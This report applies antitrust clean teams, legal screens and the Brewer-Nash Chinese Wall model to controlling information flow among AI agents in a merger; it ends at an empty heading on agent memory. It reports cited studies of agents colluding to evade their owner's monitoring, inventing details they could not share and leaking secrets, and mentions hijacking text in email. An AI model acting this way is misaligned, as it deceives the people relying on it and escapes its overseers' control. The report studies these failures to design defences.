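# Antitrust clean teams and information barriers as models for limiting what AI agents share

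## Why companies restrict information, and where AI agents raise the same problem

An information barrier is a set of rules and controls that keeps information held by one group from another group in the same organisation or system. Investment banks, law firms, accountants and insurers use them, under names such as "Chinese wall", "ethical wall" and "screen". The term "Chinese wall" became common in the United States after the stock market crash of 1929, when people began to worry that the same bank could both raise money for companies and advise investors whether to buy those companies' shares.

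Companies that plan to merge with a competitor have a harder version of the problem, because they need to study each other in detail while they are still rivals. They usually use a clean team, a small vetted group that may see both firms' sensitive data but makes no competitive decisions and passes on only filtered results.

AI agents now raise much the same problem. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over several steps, using tools and sending messages. When several agents work together, someone has to settle what each one may read and decide.

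Suppose firms A and B are rival distributors that sell the same goods to many of the same customers. They have signed a merger agreement but have not yet completed the deal. A clean agent reads both firms' price lists to estimate what the merger would save, while A's pricing agent continues to set A's prices. A's managers may learn the total savings, but B's prices must not reach A's pricing agent.

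### The two legal concerns

One concern is that rivals who learn each other's plans can stop competing. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 addresses this by outlawing contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". The U.S. Code's *Trusts, etc., in restraint of trade illegal; penalty* sets maximum penalties of $100 million for a corporation, and $1 million and ten years in prison for an individual. Two firms can break this law without agreeing on a price. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains in *Antitrust Risks of Exchanging Information Before the Deal is Done* (2018) that section 1 also prohibits competitors from exchanging information when the effect may be to lessen competition.

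Suppose B charges a hospital $10 for a case of gloves. A doesn't know this and would bid $9 to be reasonably sure of winning the business. If B's price reaches A's pricing agent, the agent can bid $9.95 and still win, and the hospital pays 95 cents more per case. If A's prices also reach B, both firms may settle at $10, because neither gains much from a price cut that the other will immediately see and match.

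Lawyers therefore use the term "competitively sensitive information" for non-public facts, such as current prices, costs, customer terms and plans, that would help a rival predict or match a firm's conduct. While reviewing a merger between two hair transplant companies, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, discovered that their chief executives had repeatedly told each other about price floors, discounts and expansion plans. The FTC allowed the merger and brought a case only over the exchange of information.

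The other concern is that merging firms must stay independent until they close the deal. The main statute is the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act (HSR Act), which requires the parties to large mergers to notify the government and wait. In 2026 a purchase may need a filing if it leaves the buyer holding more than $133.9 million in the target's shares, assets or other interests, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States 2026 HSR notification thresholds announced* (2026). Both parties file with the FTC and the Department of Justice, then normally wait 30 days while one of the agencies takes the case. If that agency wants more information, it sends each party a "second request" for documents and data. The parties must substantially comply, then typically wait another 30 days while the agency reviews what they sent, according to the FTC's description of the process.

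During the waiting period, the buyer may not take "beneficial ownership" of the target. Wilson Sonsini defines this as control of, or material influence over, the target's important business decisions, such as bids, pricing and product launches. Merging firms are "gun-jumping" if they act as one too early or if the buyer takes control before the law allows it. The maximum penalty under the HSR Act is now $53,088 a day. Information matters here mainly as a step towards control. The FTC notes that unlawful gun-jumping may include exchanging sensitive data but typically also involves coordinating the two businesses, as when a buyer insists on approving the seller's discounts.

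These laws overlap, but they cover different parties and periods. The HSR Act applies even to parties that do not compete, and its bar on early control ends with the waiting period. The section 1 concern about shared data applies to competitors and potential competitors, and it lasts longer. Wilson Sonsini points out that HSR clearance gives no safe harbour, so A and B remain exposed to section 1 liability until their deal closes and they become one company.

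The restrictions still matter this late because deals can fail. An agency may sue to block the deal, or one party may walk away, and A would then be competing against B with B's price list in its files. The FTC made this point when it challenged a merger of two aluminium tube makers and their earlier exchange of pricing data. It warned that the exchange could do greater and longer-lasting harm if the deal were delayed, changed or abandoned.

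### Barriers, clean teams and firewall orders

An ordinary information barrier keeps two bodies of data apart. In a law firm, one lawyer may hold confidences from a former client that disqualify that lawyer from a new case. A screen lets the rest of the firm take the case by keeping the disqualified lawyer out of it entirely. Its main purpose is to protect the confidences that lawyer holds, according to the North Carolina State Bar's *The Expansion of Attorney Conflict Screening*. Securities firms have a similar duty under Section 15(g) of the Securities Exchange Act, which requires them to "establish, maintain and enforce written policies and procedures" against the misuse of inside information, as quoted in Financial Planning's *Broker-Dealers' Private Information Not Private Enough*.

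A clean team deliberately combines two firms' data, because nobody can estimate the savings from a merger by looking at one firm's costs alone. The raw data therefore has to stay within the team, and somebody has to filter what the team passes on. The European Commission, in its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, describes a clean team as a restricted group of people within a company who take no part in its commercial operations and work under strict confidentiality protocols. It says an independent third party, called a trustee, can do the same job instead.

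In both arrangements, the people who know confidential information should not be the people who make decisions it could affect. The screened lawyer knows the old client's secrets and stays out of the new case, and the clean team knows B's prices and stays out of A's pricing. The clean team carries an additional risk because it must pass some information on to be useful, while a screen works perfectly when it lets nothing through.

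A firewall order differs in that the government imposes it, as a condition of a merger. It requires the merged firm to keep rivals' or customers' data away from named parts of the business after closing. The office supplier Staples accepted one in early 2019 when it merged with Essendant, a wholesaler. Essendant sold to independent dealers, who competed with Staples for mid-sized business customers. The FTC alleged that if Staples could see the dealers' data, it could bid higher against them than it otherwise would, as in the glove example. Under the order, only Staples employees who perform wholesale functions may see that data, and the FTC may appoint a monitor.

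The commissioners approved the Staples settlement by only three votes to two. Agencies have used orders of this kind mainly in mergers between companies at different levels of a supply chain, and *Behavioral Remedies in U.S. Merger Settlements* (2020) reports that officials at both US agencies had come to question whether such remedies are ever appropriate.

The main public statement of US practice on clean teams is *Avoiding antitrust pitfalls during pre-merger negotiations and due diligence*, a blog post published on March 20, 2018 by Vedova, Clopper and Edwards (2018) of the FTC's Bureau of Competition. "Due diligence" is the buyer's investigation of the target before it commits to the deal. Vedova, Clopper and Edwards accept that merging companies have a legitimate need for detailed information about each other, and tell them to set up a process and police it. They give separate advice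 for the firm that discloses data and the firm that receives it, covering each stage from the first selection of documents to the destruction of the data.

It is non-binding staff guidance. By its own account, its suggestions are neither exhaustive nor the only way to protect sensitive data, and whether a safeguard works depends on the facts of each case. Deal lawyers still take it seriously. *Pre-Merger Information Sharing* (Schneider and Greenfield, 2018) called it "highly recommended reading" for people who work on mergers. One reason may be its warning that FTC staff may open a separate investigation if they find that the parties broke their own protocols. European guidance is more limited. The Commission's 2023 guidelines were its first to highlight clean teams, according to the law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2023), which regretted that they covered the subject so briefly.

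### How information moves between AI agents

A language model produces each output from its context, which is all the text available to it for that output. The context usually holds the instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents or search results that the surrounding software has added. B's price list can influence anything the model produces next if it is in the context, but the model has no access to the list if it was in neither the context nor the training data.

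An agent gets new material into its context largely through tool calls. The model outputs a structured request, for example to open a file, query a database or send an email. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. Larger jobs often involve more than one agent. An orchestrator, which may be an agent or a conventional program, divides the work and collects the results. It can start subagents, each with its own context and part of the task. Agents may also use shared memory, such as a folder or database that several of them can read and write. Unlike a context, shared memory can last from one task to the next.

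Each of these links can carry restricted information. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists what a platform should log to detect improper coordination: the messages between agents, their actions (including prices and calls to outside software), and every read or write to memory. The paper also describes shared memory and persistent chat channels as highly conducive to collusion, and suggests that designers may need to keep agents from seeing full conversation histories.

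*Example – A price that nobody meant to share*

The clean agent is working through the two price lists. To keep track, it saves a note in a project folder: "B charges the hospital $10 for gloves". The next morning, A's pricing agent is preparing a bid for the same hospital and searches the company's files for the hospital's name. The search returns the note, which puts B's price in the pricing agent's context, and the agent sets its bid at $9.95.

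Each step in this example is routine, and no one told either agent to share anything. The FTC guidance mentions a similar human mistake, in which an employee saves clean-team material on a drive that colleagues can open. But agents search, copy and summarise files as part of their normal work, and may do so many times an hour.

### Whose agents they are

How much of the law applies depends more on who owns the agents than on the software. An agent's owner here means the person or firm it acts for.

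**Subagents of one owner.** Antitrust law does little to restrict what parts of a single company share with each other. In the leading case, *Copperweld Corp. v. Independence Tube Corp.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to three that a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire with each other under section 1. Copperweld had bought the Regal Tube business in 1972 and ran it as a wholly owned subsidiary. After a former Regal officer set up a competing steel tubing company, Independence Tube, Copperweld sent a warning letter to the company that was to supply Independence Tube's mill. The supplier backed out, and Independence Tube started production nine months late. A jury found that Copperweld and Regal had conspired with each other, and the damages came to nearly $7.5 million after trebling, but the Supreme Court reversed.

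Section 1 treats joint action severely because such action removes what the Court called "independent centers of decisionmaking" from the market. Two officers of one firm are not independent centers, and neither are a company and its internal division. Regal had been an internal division under its previous owner, and the Court saw no reason why separate incorporation should make it more dangerous. It compared parent and subsidiary to a team of horses "under the control of a single driver".

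The majority admitted that this leaves a gap, since one large firm can restrain trade as much as two smaller ones acting together. It said Congress left the gap on purpose, and that merger review and the law against monopolisation still apply to the single firm. It did not decide what happens when the parent owns only part of the subsidiary.

This reasoning easily covers a company's subagents, which resemble its divisions or employees. If the subagent that buys stock tells the subagent that sets prices what the stock cost, the exchange doesn't combine separate economic interests, so Section 1 gives the company no reason to put a barrier between them. The company may even have a reason not to, because, as the Court observed, a firm may need internal coordination to compete effectively.

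A merger order can change this, as it did for Staples, which had to build a wall inside what was by then one enterprise. Otherwise the reasons for a barrier inside one owner's system come from elsewhere:

- Privacy. A subagent that plans work rotas may need to know that an employee is away, but not the medical reason.
- Conflicts of interest. A bank's subagent that helps a client prepare a takeover should not feed the one that recommends shares.
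- Security. A subagent that reads email from strangers may meet text written to hijack it, and is safer without access to the payroll.

The comparison with *Copperweld* is also imperfect because an owner of AI agents cannot assume that they serve its interests. The Court could assume this of a subsidiary because the parent can step in whenever the subsidiary does not. Idowu and colleagues use "collusion" for any undesired cooperation among agents, which would include two subagents of one company working together to evade the company's own monitoring. Antitrust law has no name for this, since the only victim may be the owner, so it belongs under security.

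**Agents of one provider, serving clients with opposed interests.** Suppose that A and B each rent a pricing agent from the same software company. *Copperweld* does not protect them, because they are separate businesses even if they share a provider. The European Commission treats this as an indirect exchange of information. It says that one company's pricing tool could amount to collusion between competitors if it pools their sensitive data and they have access to it. A client that hands over its data may be liable if it could reasonably have foreseen that the provider would pass the data to a rival, and accepted that risk, but it is not liable if the provider did so unforeseeably and without its knowledge. The provider may be liable too. Its position is close to that of a law firm with clients on both sides of a dispute, except that the law firm can put different people on each matter,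 while the software company may be running copies of one model for everybody.

**Agents of rival owners.** If A's agent sends a price list directly to B's agent, it is natural to treat A as having sent it to B. Section 1 then applies much as it would to an email between two sales managers, and it should make little difference that no human wrote or read the message. Rivals may also coordinate without any message. In tacit coordination, they reach a cooperative outcome, such as high prices, by observing and adapting to each other without an agreement, and a barrier against exchanges does not prevent this.

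The merger of A and B does not fit neatly under any one of these headings. Suppose the clean agent and the pricing agent both run on A's servers, under one orchestrator that A controls. If they shared information freely, B's price list could reach A's pricing agent while B is still a competitor. An engineer at A might still conclude that they can share anything, because both look like subagents of one owner. But signing a merger agreement does not make A and B a single firm, and *Copperweld* protects them only once they are one. Until closing, A has to treat the link between these two agents as a link to a competitor.

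## Deciding which information to restrict

Before A and B can build a barrier, their lawyers must decide what it should hold back. They usually start by asking what a rival could do with each kind of information. Current and future prices are the most sensitive, followed by costs, the terms each customer gets, and strategic plans such as opening a warehouse or leaving a region. The law firm WilmerHale adds customer names, which make a price much more useful to a rival. The European Commission regards some subjects as generally harmless, including the overall state of an industry, public policy, and technical matters that are not confidential, such as safety standards.

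### Two exchanges the FTC challenged

The hair transplant case involved Bosley, the largest manager of hair transplant practices in the United States, and its competitor Hair Club. The FTC's *Analysis to Agreement Containing Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2013) alleges that for at least four years their chief executives shared price floors, details of future products and of facilities they meant to close, and other plans. Bosley considered this business as usual and indicated that it had similar exchanges with other competitors.

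The FTC saw three risks. Talk about prices or strategy can turn into a conspiracy, and it can also help rivals coordinate without any agreement. Even without coordination, a firm that knows its rival's plans can safely compete less hard, for instance by withholding a discount it would otherwise have offered. This last risk is the most relevant to A's pricing agent, which can do the harm alone, as in the glove example.

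The FTC weighed these risks against possible benefits and found no legitimate purpose for the exchange. Its order still lets Bosley share information reasonably necessary for legally supervised due diligence. Sharing the same price floor may therefore be unlawful in a call between chief executives but lawful in a properly run merger review.

The aluminium tube maker Insilco had a real deal to assess, since it had agreed in July 1996 to buy its competitor Helima. Before closing, it asked for and received descriptions of Helima's past customer negotiations, along with its price quotes and future pricing strategy for each customer, according to the FTC's *In the Matter of Insilco Corporation* (1998). The FTC objected to the form of this data as well as its subject. The data was "non-aggregated" and "customer-specific", so a reader could tell what an individual customer paid or cost to supply.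 In *Insilco Corporation; Analysis To Aid Public Comment* (1997), the FTC explained that the transfer was particularly harmful because the two firms were the only competitors in two markets and their products were fairly interchangeable.

The Insilco order bars the company from exchanging such data before a deal closes, along with pricing plans, competitive strategies, and the formulas behind costs or prices. If a buyer needs the data to assess a deal, an independent agent (here a person or firm) may mask the customers' identities and pass it on. The ban on formulas matters for AI because a pricing agent's instructions might include a rule such as "match the lowest competing bid, then add 2%", and a rival who read that rule could predict future bids. A and B should therefore restrict their pricing agents' instructions as well as their prices.

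Both companies settled, so no court tested the FTC's reasoning.

### Public, old and aggregated data

Lawyers have traditionally worried less about data that is public, old or aggregated. The European Commission accepts this in general, but its 2023 guidelines attach conditions to each category:

- **Public data.** Information is public only if competitors and customers can readily get it. If the cost of collecting it would put them off, it is not public. Rivals may also break the law by exchanging a more detailed or more frequent version of what is already published.
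- **Old data.** No fixed age makes data safe. Prices may count as historical if they are several times older than the industry's usual contract or pricing cycle. If hospitals renegotiate every year, last year's glove prices are still sensitive, while prices from six years ago probably are not.
- **Aggregated data.** Totals and averages are less risky if nobody can trace them to one firm. But where a few firms hold most of the market, even an average can reveal that one of them has cut its price. How much aggregation is enough is a question for the section on releasing results.

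The European rules are also stricter on the firm that receives the information. The European Commission presumes that a company takes account of what a competitor tells it, unless the company publicly distances itself or reports the contact to the authorities. Some exchanges, such as those about current prices and future pricing intentions, can break the law "by object", meaning no one has to prove an effect on the market.

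The EU's Court of Justice has suggested that a company can rebut the presumption by proving that it never received a message or never looked at the relevant part. This could be easier to prove for an AI agent than for a sales manager, because a complete log shows whether B's price list ever entered the agent's context.

Confidence in the three "safe" categories has weakened since 2023. The OECD's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026) describes how Denmark began publishing the prices individual firms charged for ready-mixed concrete in three regions. Average prices for the published grades rose by 15-20% within a year, probably because the firms competed less hard, and Denmark later stopped publishing them. The OECD also expects language models to make it easier to turn company filings, investor calls and trade press into useful intelligence about competitors. Public information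 that was too scattered to use may therefore become sensitive once somebody has collected it.

The European Union's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026) takes account of a 2024 Court of Justice ruling on Portuguese banks. It concludes that sensitive information is an open-ended category and that no level of detail can be considered safe without knowing the context. A list of categories is still a useful start, but lawyers must also ask whether the particular reader could use the information to predict what a rival will do in the particular market.

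### Sharing the least needed at each stage

The FTC staff guidance advises companies to share only the information that effective due diligence requires, and to tie each disclosure to a specific question about the deal. A request for a company's customer files would fail this test, but a question about what it pays suppliers for the 50 products both companies sell might pass if only the clean team sees the answer.

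How much information bidders need also depends on the stage of the deal. Early on, if five distributors are considering a bid for B, its total revenue and broad cost figures may be enough. Later, one or two serious bidders may need costs by product, and B should then insist on stronger safeguards, such as a clean team agreement. The European Commission likewise says that what a deal requires may change from stage to stage, and that the parties must keep reassessing it.

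The FTC also warns the disclosing firm to consider whether bidders can piece documents together to discover something confidential. It specifically mentions schedules that a firm adds later to the data room, where bidders read documents online. Suppose B uploads a price file that calls the hospital "customer 17". A week later it adds a delivery schedule that gives customer 17's street address. A bidder who reads both files can work out what the hospital pays, even though each file looks harmless alone. The risk is greater in a market with only a few well-known firms, because a reader has fewer names to guess from.

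### Contextual integrity and allowed sets

Research on AI agents approaches the same problem through contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by Helen Nissenbaum. It holds that a flow of information is proper if it fits the norms of the setting in which it takes place. The theory describes each flow by five elements, which for B's glove price might be:

- sender: B
- recipient: the clean agent
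- subject: B and the hospital
- type of information: a current price
- condition of transfer: only for estimating savings, under the clean team agreement.

Changing any one of these creates a different flow, which someone has to judge afresh, as *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) explains. If the clean agent forwards the price to A's pricing agent, the number is the same but the recipient and purpose are different. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) likewise concludes that when an AI system with long-term memory has legitimate access to information, moving that information into another context is not automatically legitimate.

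Competition lawyers reason in a similar way. Business at OECD's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), which gives the business view, says that the treatment of an exchange depends on what companies share, with whom, through which channels and for what purpose. But consent plays a different role in antitrust than in medicine, where a patient's consent can make it proper to pass on a record. The consent of A and B, like that of Bosley and Hair Club when they exchanged their plans, does not show that their exchange is proper, because antitrust law protects their customers, who have not agreed to anything.

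An agent needs these norms in a form that software can check, because models do not apply them reliably on their own. In simulated conversations in *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026), agents also told secrets to people who were not entitled to them. One solution is an allowed set, which lists the sensitive fields that a task needs. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) uses allowed sets in 1,000 test scenarios, including some on merger due diligence. A leak occurs when a sensitive field outside the allowed set appears in a message, a file or another channel. The typical scenario has 29 sensitive fields and allows three.

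Two experts in the relevant profession rate every field from "definitely required" to "definitely not required", and a field is allowed only if both rate it at least probably required. Their agreement was substantial throughout but lowest for corporate scenarios, at 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which suggests that business needs are harder to determine than medical ones. The rules also vary by channel, so an agent might be allowed to send a field to a colleague but not to write it to a permanent file.

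Sometimes an agent needs only an answer derived from a field, not the field itself. *MNC* (2026) gives the example of an agent that schedules meetings, which needs one time that suits everybody but not the reasons people are busy at other times.

### Sorting eight fields of A and B

A also runs an integration-planning agent, which prepares to combine the two firms' warehouses and software after closing. The agent reports to A's operations managers and exchanges messages with B's planners. Most customer contracts last a year. For each data field, the lawyers ask whether the agent needs the information for its task, and whether anyone the agent shares it with could use it to compete less hard.

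| Field | Clean agent | A's pricing agent | Integration-planning agent | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's current price for each customer | Yes, with codes for names | No | No | The estimate needs prices but not names |
| B's planned price changes | No | No | No | No merger task needs them |
| B's purchase costs | Yes | No | No | Joint buying is a main source of savings |
| B's prices from six years ago | No | No | No | The risk is low, but no task needs them |
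| B's spare warehouse space | Yes | No | As a broad range | Exact figures would show how much more B could sell |
| B's ordering software | No | No | Yes | Planners must connect the systems |
| B's published catalogue prices | Yes | Yes, from B's website | No | Any customer can look them up |
| A's current price for each customer | Yes, with the same codes | Yes | No | The planning agent exchanges messages with B |

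A's pricing agent gets only the information it would have without the merger, a simple check that works for any agent that makes competitive decisions. Although the clean agent is trusted with secrets, it gets only the ones it has a use for.

The codes would have helped earlier, when the pricing agent found the clean agent's note by searching for the hospital's name. The note would have read "B charges customer 17 $10 for gloves", and the search would not have found it.

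The warehouse row is the most debatable. The European Commission counts capacity as potentially sensitive, so a cautious lawyer might refuse to disclose even a range and instead let the clean agent answer a narrower question, such as whether B's stock would fit into A's main warehouse.

### Where the sorting breaks down

Companies keep much of their information in free text, such as emails, minutes and contracts, which has no labelled fields. Suppose B's IT manager writes: "The new ordering system goes live in March, just before we cut glove prices by 5%." The integration-planning agent is allowed to read the first half of that sentence but not the second. In an ordinary deal, a lawyer would black out the second half before uploading the email. Redacting in advance is harder when an agent searches for its own material, because nobody knows beforehand which documents it will access, as *Privacy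 Conductor* (2026) points out.

Simple filters are a poor substitute for the lawyer. When El Yagoubi and colleagues compared ways of detecting leaks, a search for exact planted markers found 8% of them. Adding patterns for known formats, such as card numbers, raised this to 18%. Because most of the leaks were paraphrases, a language model that judged meaning did much better, finding about 93%. A could use such a model to sort B's documents, but the model would have to read them in full, so A should treat it as part of the clean team. The section on enforcement covers how software can keep a restriction attached to a document after sorting.

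El Yagoubi and colleagues fix each allowed set before the task starts, but the information a task requires can change along the way. While planning delivery routes, for example, the integration-planning agent may discover that it needs to know which customers each of B's warehouses serves. An employee in that position would ask a lawyer, who could approve the request, refuse it, or have the clean team supply a filtered answer.

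An agent can ask too, but it may do so many times an hour. If a lawyer has to approve every request, the work will become very slow, and if the agent can decide for itself what it needs, the limit will barely restrict it. A reasonable compromise is for lawyers to approve routine categories in advance, such as questions about software, and to review anything that involves prices, costs or customers. There is little evidence yet on how well agents would handle this. *PiSAs* (2026), a test of agents that share data between users, does not cover norms that change during a session.

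Refusing to share information can also cause problems. In *PAC-BENCH*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that agents working under privacy limits sometimes invented details they could not share. The software should therefore flag any field it withholds, and someone should check that the resulting plan does not rest on a made-up number.

Outside a merger, the norms for sharing information may be unclear. A and B can consult a written agreement, but *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an agent may work across many contexts at once and that its designers may struggle to identify the relevant norms beforehand.

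An agent can also work out a restricted fact from permitted ones. Suppose the integration-planning agent learns that one of B's warehouses shipped 4,000 cases of gloves last month and earned $40,000 from them. Dividing the revenue by the number of cases gives $10 a case, even though neither figure is itself a price. If that warehouse supplies only the hospital, A now knows what B charges the hospital.

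The FTC's warning about piecing documents together applies here, but with too many combinations for people to review by hand. The 29 fields in a typical *AgentLeak* scenario can form more than 500 million combinations. What recipients can infer also depends on what they already know. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) describes leaks in which an agent omits a fact but reveals enough context for the recipient to deduce it. Filters struggle to detect these leaks because the fact itself never appears. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) observes that even a refusal can reveal information. If B's agent answers questions about every warehouse except one, A may guess that B plans to close it.

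Limits on individual agents do not solve this. A designer might cap how much each agent's output *O* reveals about its own secret *S*, written as *I*(*O*; *S*) ≤ *ε*, where *I* is mutual information (how much one variable tells you about another) and *ε* is the cap. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) shows that a chain of agents can reveal much more than these caps suggest, because later agents reuse and transform what earlier ones produced. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) cites research in which an attacker combined harmless answers from several agents to reconstruct facts that none of them had stated. Prompts for step-by-step reasoning blocked only 31-39% of these reconstructions.

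The same ability can help the lawyers decide what to restrict. *PrivacyFlow* has an agent simulate the consequences on the recipient's side before it sends anything. The clean team could go further by giving a test agent everything that A's pricing agent is due to see and asking it to estimate B's prices. A close estimate would show that the team plans to share too much. A poor estimate would be weaker evidence that the information is safe to share, since a better model, or one with another month of A's sales records, might still succeed.

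## Assigning people and agents to each side

Once the lawyers for A and B decide what the clean agent may read, they must decide who may see the same data and who may run the agent. Companies can draw on settled practice when assigning people.

### Who may join a clean team

Clean team members should have no way to use what they learn against the other firm. The FTC guidance therefore excludes anyone responsible for competitive planning, pricing or strategy. Companies should have outside lawyers vet every member, including people who join later, and bring in outside consultants when the firms have to exchange sensitive data. Firm A's sales director could not join, but a consultant who used to work in the industry probably could.

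Written agreements set out who can join a clean team and how. In May 2026 the investment firm EQT was considering an offer for the testing company Intertek. Intertek's *Clean Team Agreement* (2026) limits each team to people who need the data and who, from the day they join, take no part in pricing, sales, marketing or research where the two sides compete. Both sides can agree to exceptions in writing. To add an employee, EQT must send Intertek the person's name and job function and get its written consent, but Intertek is treated as consenting if it doesn't reply within twelve hours. A person proposed at 7pm could therefore start at 7am, which leaves little time for vetting.

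Each employee must confirm in writing that they will not pass the data on, copy it outside the rules or use it for any other purpose. An outside adviser can confirm once for everyone in its firm. The two sides may set up several teams for different kinds of data. Intertek's *Joint Defence Agreement* (2026) reserves certain information for outside lawyers and experts, so employees never see it.

These rules often exclude the people who understand prices best. Hargreaves Lansdown's *Clean Team Confidentiality Agreement* (2024) was signed when a group of investors was considering a bid for the British investment platform. It still allows an employee who currently makes pricing or sales decisions to join the clean team if the employer "quarantines" them from those decisions.

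Both agreements also restrict a member's later work, because nobody can delete a person's memory. If the deal fails, Intertek's agreement bars members from commercial roles for twelve months. Hargreaves Lansdown's sets a minimum of six months, and longer if the information could still affect competition. Most of A's and B's customer contracts last a year. If renewals fall evenly through the year, about half the prices a member saw will still be in force after six months, and almost none after twelve. Knowledge of B's costs or plans may stay useful for longer.

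M&Science's *Why M&A Plays*, a guide for deal teams, warns against choosing people from operations for a clean team, since the business may have to do without them during a cool-off period if the deal does not close.

### How law firms screen a lawyer

Law firms start from the assumption that colleagues share what they know. Under the American Bar Association's model *Rule 1.10* (2023), which states adapt, one lawyer's conflict of interest generally disqualifies the whole firm, a principle lawyers call imputation.

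Suppose a lawyer who advised B on its hospital contracts moves to the firm that represents A in a dispute over those contracts. Without an exception, A would have to find another firm. The model rule lets A's firm continue if it screens the new lawyer in time, notifies B in writing and pays the lawyer no part of the fee from the case, which removes one reason for the lawyer to help with it.

A screen needs to be set up early because it cannot undo a conversation that has already taken place. According to Downey Law Group's *Ethics Screens* (2011), the model rules' definition of a screen requires the firm to act promptly, isolate the lawyer from the matter and protect the client's information.

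States differ on when they allow screens. The State Bar of California's *Rule 1.10* does not allow one if the lawyer substantially participated in the same matter or a closely related one. In Illinois, an ethics opinion summarised in the Illinois State Bar Association's *Rule 1.10 Imputation of Conflicts of Interest* allows screening only when a lawyer joins a firm, not to separate lawyers who already work together.

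Imputation is a sensible starting point for agents too. If several agents can read the same memory, A should treat them all as having seen whatever any one of them wrote there. The Illinois approach also suggests that A should separate its agents before the clean agent opens B's price list. If A's pricing agent has already shared a memory store with the clean agent, a new access rule comes too late, and A should start a new pricing agent with a clean store.

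### The Brewer-Nash model

*The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) turned the financial industry's rules into a mathematical model that software could enforce. Their example is an analyst who must not advise a company while holding inside knowledge of its competitor.

The model arranges information in three levels. The lowest level consists of objects, which are files, each about a single company. All the files about one company form a company dataset, and the datasets of competing companies form a conflict class.

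**The read rule.** A reader may open any file at first. After that, the reader may open a new file only if it belongs to a company whose files the reader has already opened, or to a conflict class in which the reader has opened nothing. Write *X*(*o*) for the conflict class of file *o*, and *Y*(*o*) for its company dataset. A reader may open file *r* only if, for every file *c* that the reader has already opened,

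*X*(*c*) ≠ *X*(*r*) or *Y*(*c*) = *Y*(*r*).

It follows that nobody can read more than one company's files in each conflict class.

Suppose a consulting firm advises three distributors, A, B and C, and two banks, D and E. An analyst who opens A's files can no longer open B's or C's, but still has a free choice between the banks. Once the analyst chooses D, E is closed as well. The firm could assign its analysts like this:

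| Analyst | Distributor | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | D |
| 2 | B | E |
| 3 | C | D |

The firm needs at least three analysts, because each can cover only one distributor. The same three can cover both banks, so the banks don't raise the minimum. In general, the minimum number of separate readers equals the size of the largest conflict class, so a firm that advised five distributors would need five.

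The minimum number of analysts is enough only if somebody plans their assignments. If all three choose bank D, none of them can read E's files, and the firm must hire a fourth.

The rule also depends on what each reader has already read, unlike an ordinary access list. If analyst 2 falls ill, a manager must check what a colleague has read before giving them B's files, so the system has to record every file each reader opens.

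**The write rule.** The read rule leaves an indirect route open. Analyst 1 could copy A's prices into bank D's files, where analyst 3, who works for A's competitor C, could read them. Brewer and Nash therefore let a reader write to a file only if the reader may open it and can read no unsanitised file from any other company. In symbols, a reader may not write to file *b* if the reader can read some file *a* for which

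*Y*(*a*) ≠ *Y*(*b*) and *Y*(*a*) ≠ *Y*₀,

where *Y*₀ is a special dataset for sanitised information.

This restriction is severe. Analyst 1 has read the files of both A and D, so she can no longer write to either company's files. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, pointed out that the original rule permits writing only early in a system's use. He proposed letting the set of conflicts change as people write, so that the system adds new walls to block the indirect routes.

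Analysts often need to compare a company with its industry, which the read rule would prevent. Brewer and Nash therefore exempt sanitised information, meaning information disguised so that readers cannot tell which company it came from. This information goes into *Y*₀, the only dataset in its conflict class, so everyone may read it. They prove that under these rules, raw information stays within its own company's dataset, while sanitised information can move freely.

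The proof assumes that the disguise works. Brewer and Nash acknowledge that it works only if there is enough data to stop readers from working out the source, but they set that problem aside. Under their write rule, a person who has read A's raw files cannot write to *Y*₀ either, because those files are unsanitised and belong to a different dataset. Somebody outside the model's rules must therefore produce the sanitised data.

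### Why a clean team breaks the read rule

A and B belong to the same conflict class, so the read rule would stop the clean agent from opening the second price list. The clean agent needs an exception because the savings estimate requires both lists.

A clean team also needs an exception from the write rule. Without it, a member who has seen both firms' raw prices could not write a report for A or B, or even put an average into the sanitised dataset. The team is in effect the trusted party that Brewer and Nash left out of their model. Its safety depends on keeping its members away from competitive decisions and on filtering what they pass on (see the section on releasing results).

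A's pricing agent needs no exception, since the lawyers have already barred it from B's confidential files.

Brewer and Nash applied the rules to the human user rather than to each program separately, because otherwise a user could open one competitor's files in one program and the other's in a second. The same mistake is easy to make with AI agents. Suppose A's orchestrator starts one subagent to read A's prices and another to read B's. Each subagent obeys the read rule, but both report to the orchestrator, which then has both sets of prices. A should therefore apply the rule to whatever collects the results, and to the person or firm that can read them.

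### What changes when the reader is an agent

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually build agents that receive a task, work through it, return an answer and then reset. If the clean agent works this way, several staffing problems become much smaller. Company A can start a fresh agent for the merger work and delete its context afterwards, so the agent needs no twelve-month break from pricing. The minimum number of readers also matters less, because a consulting firm that needed five analysts for five distributors could quickly start five agents instead.

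Vetting is also different for a new agent, which has no work history to examine. The lawyers should instead check which files and tools it can reach, where it saves its notes and who receives its output. They should also review its instructions. For example, an agent that A has told to increase A's profit margins should not read B's prices, even if its formal task is to estimate savings.

A signed undertaking works partly because an employee who breaks it may lose a job or face a lawsuit. Neither can happen to an agent, so a person or firm has to give the undertaking on its behalf. The engineers who maintain the agent may also be able to read its context and logs, so A should vet them and list them as clean team members. If one of them also maintains the pricing agent, A should choose someone else for the clean team.

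Copies of an agent's context may remain in logs and backups after deletion, which the section on auditing covers. Two fresh agents that run on the same model may make similar choices without sharing any data, which the section on coordination covers.

### When agents keep a memory

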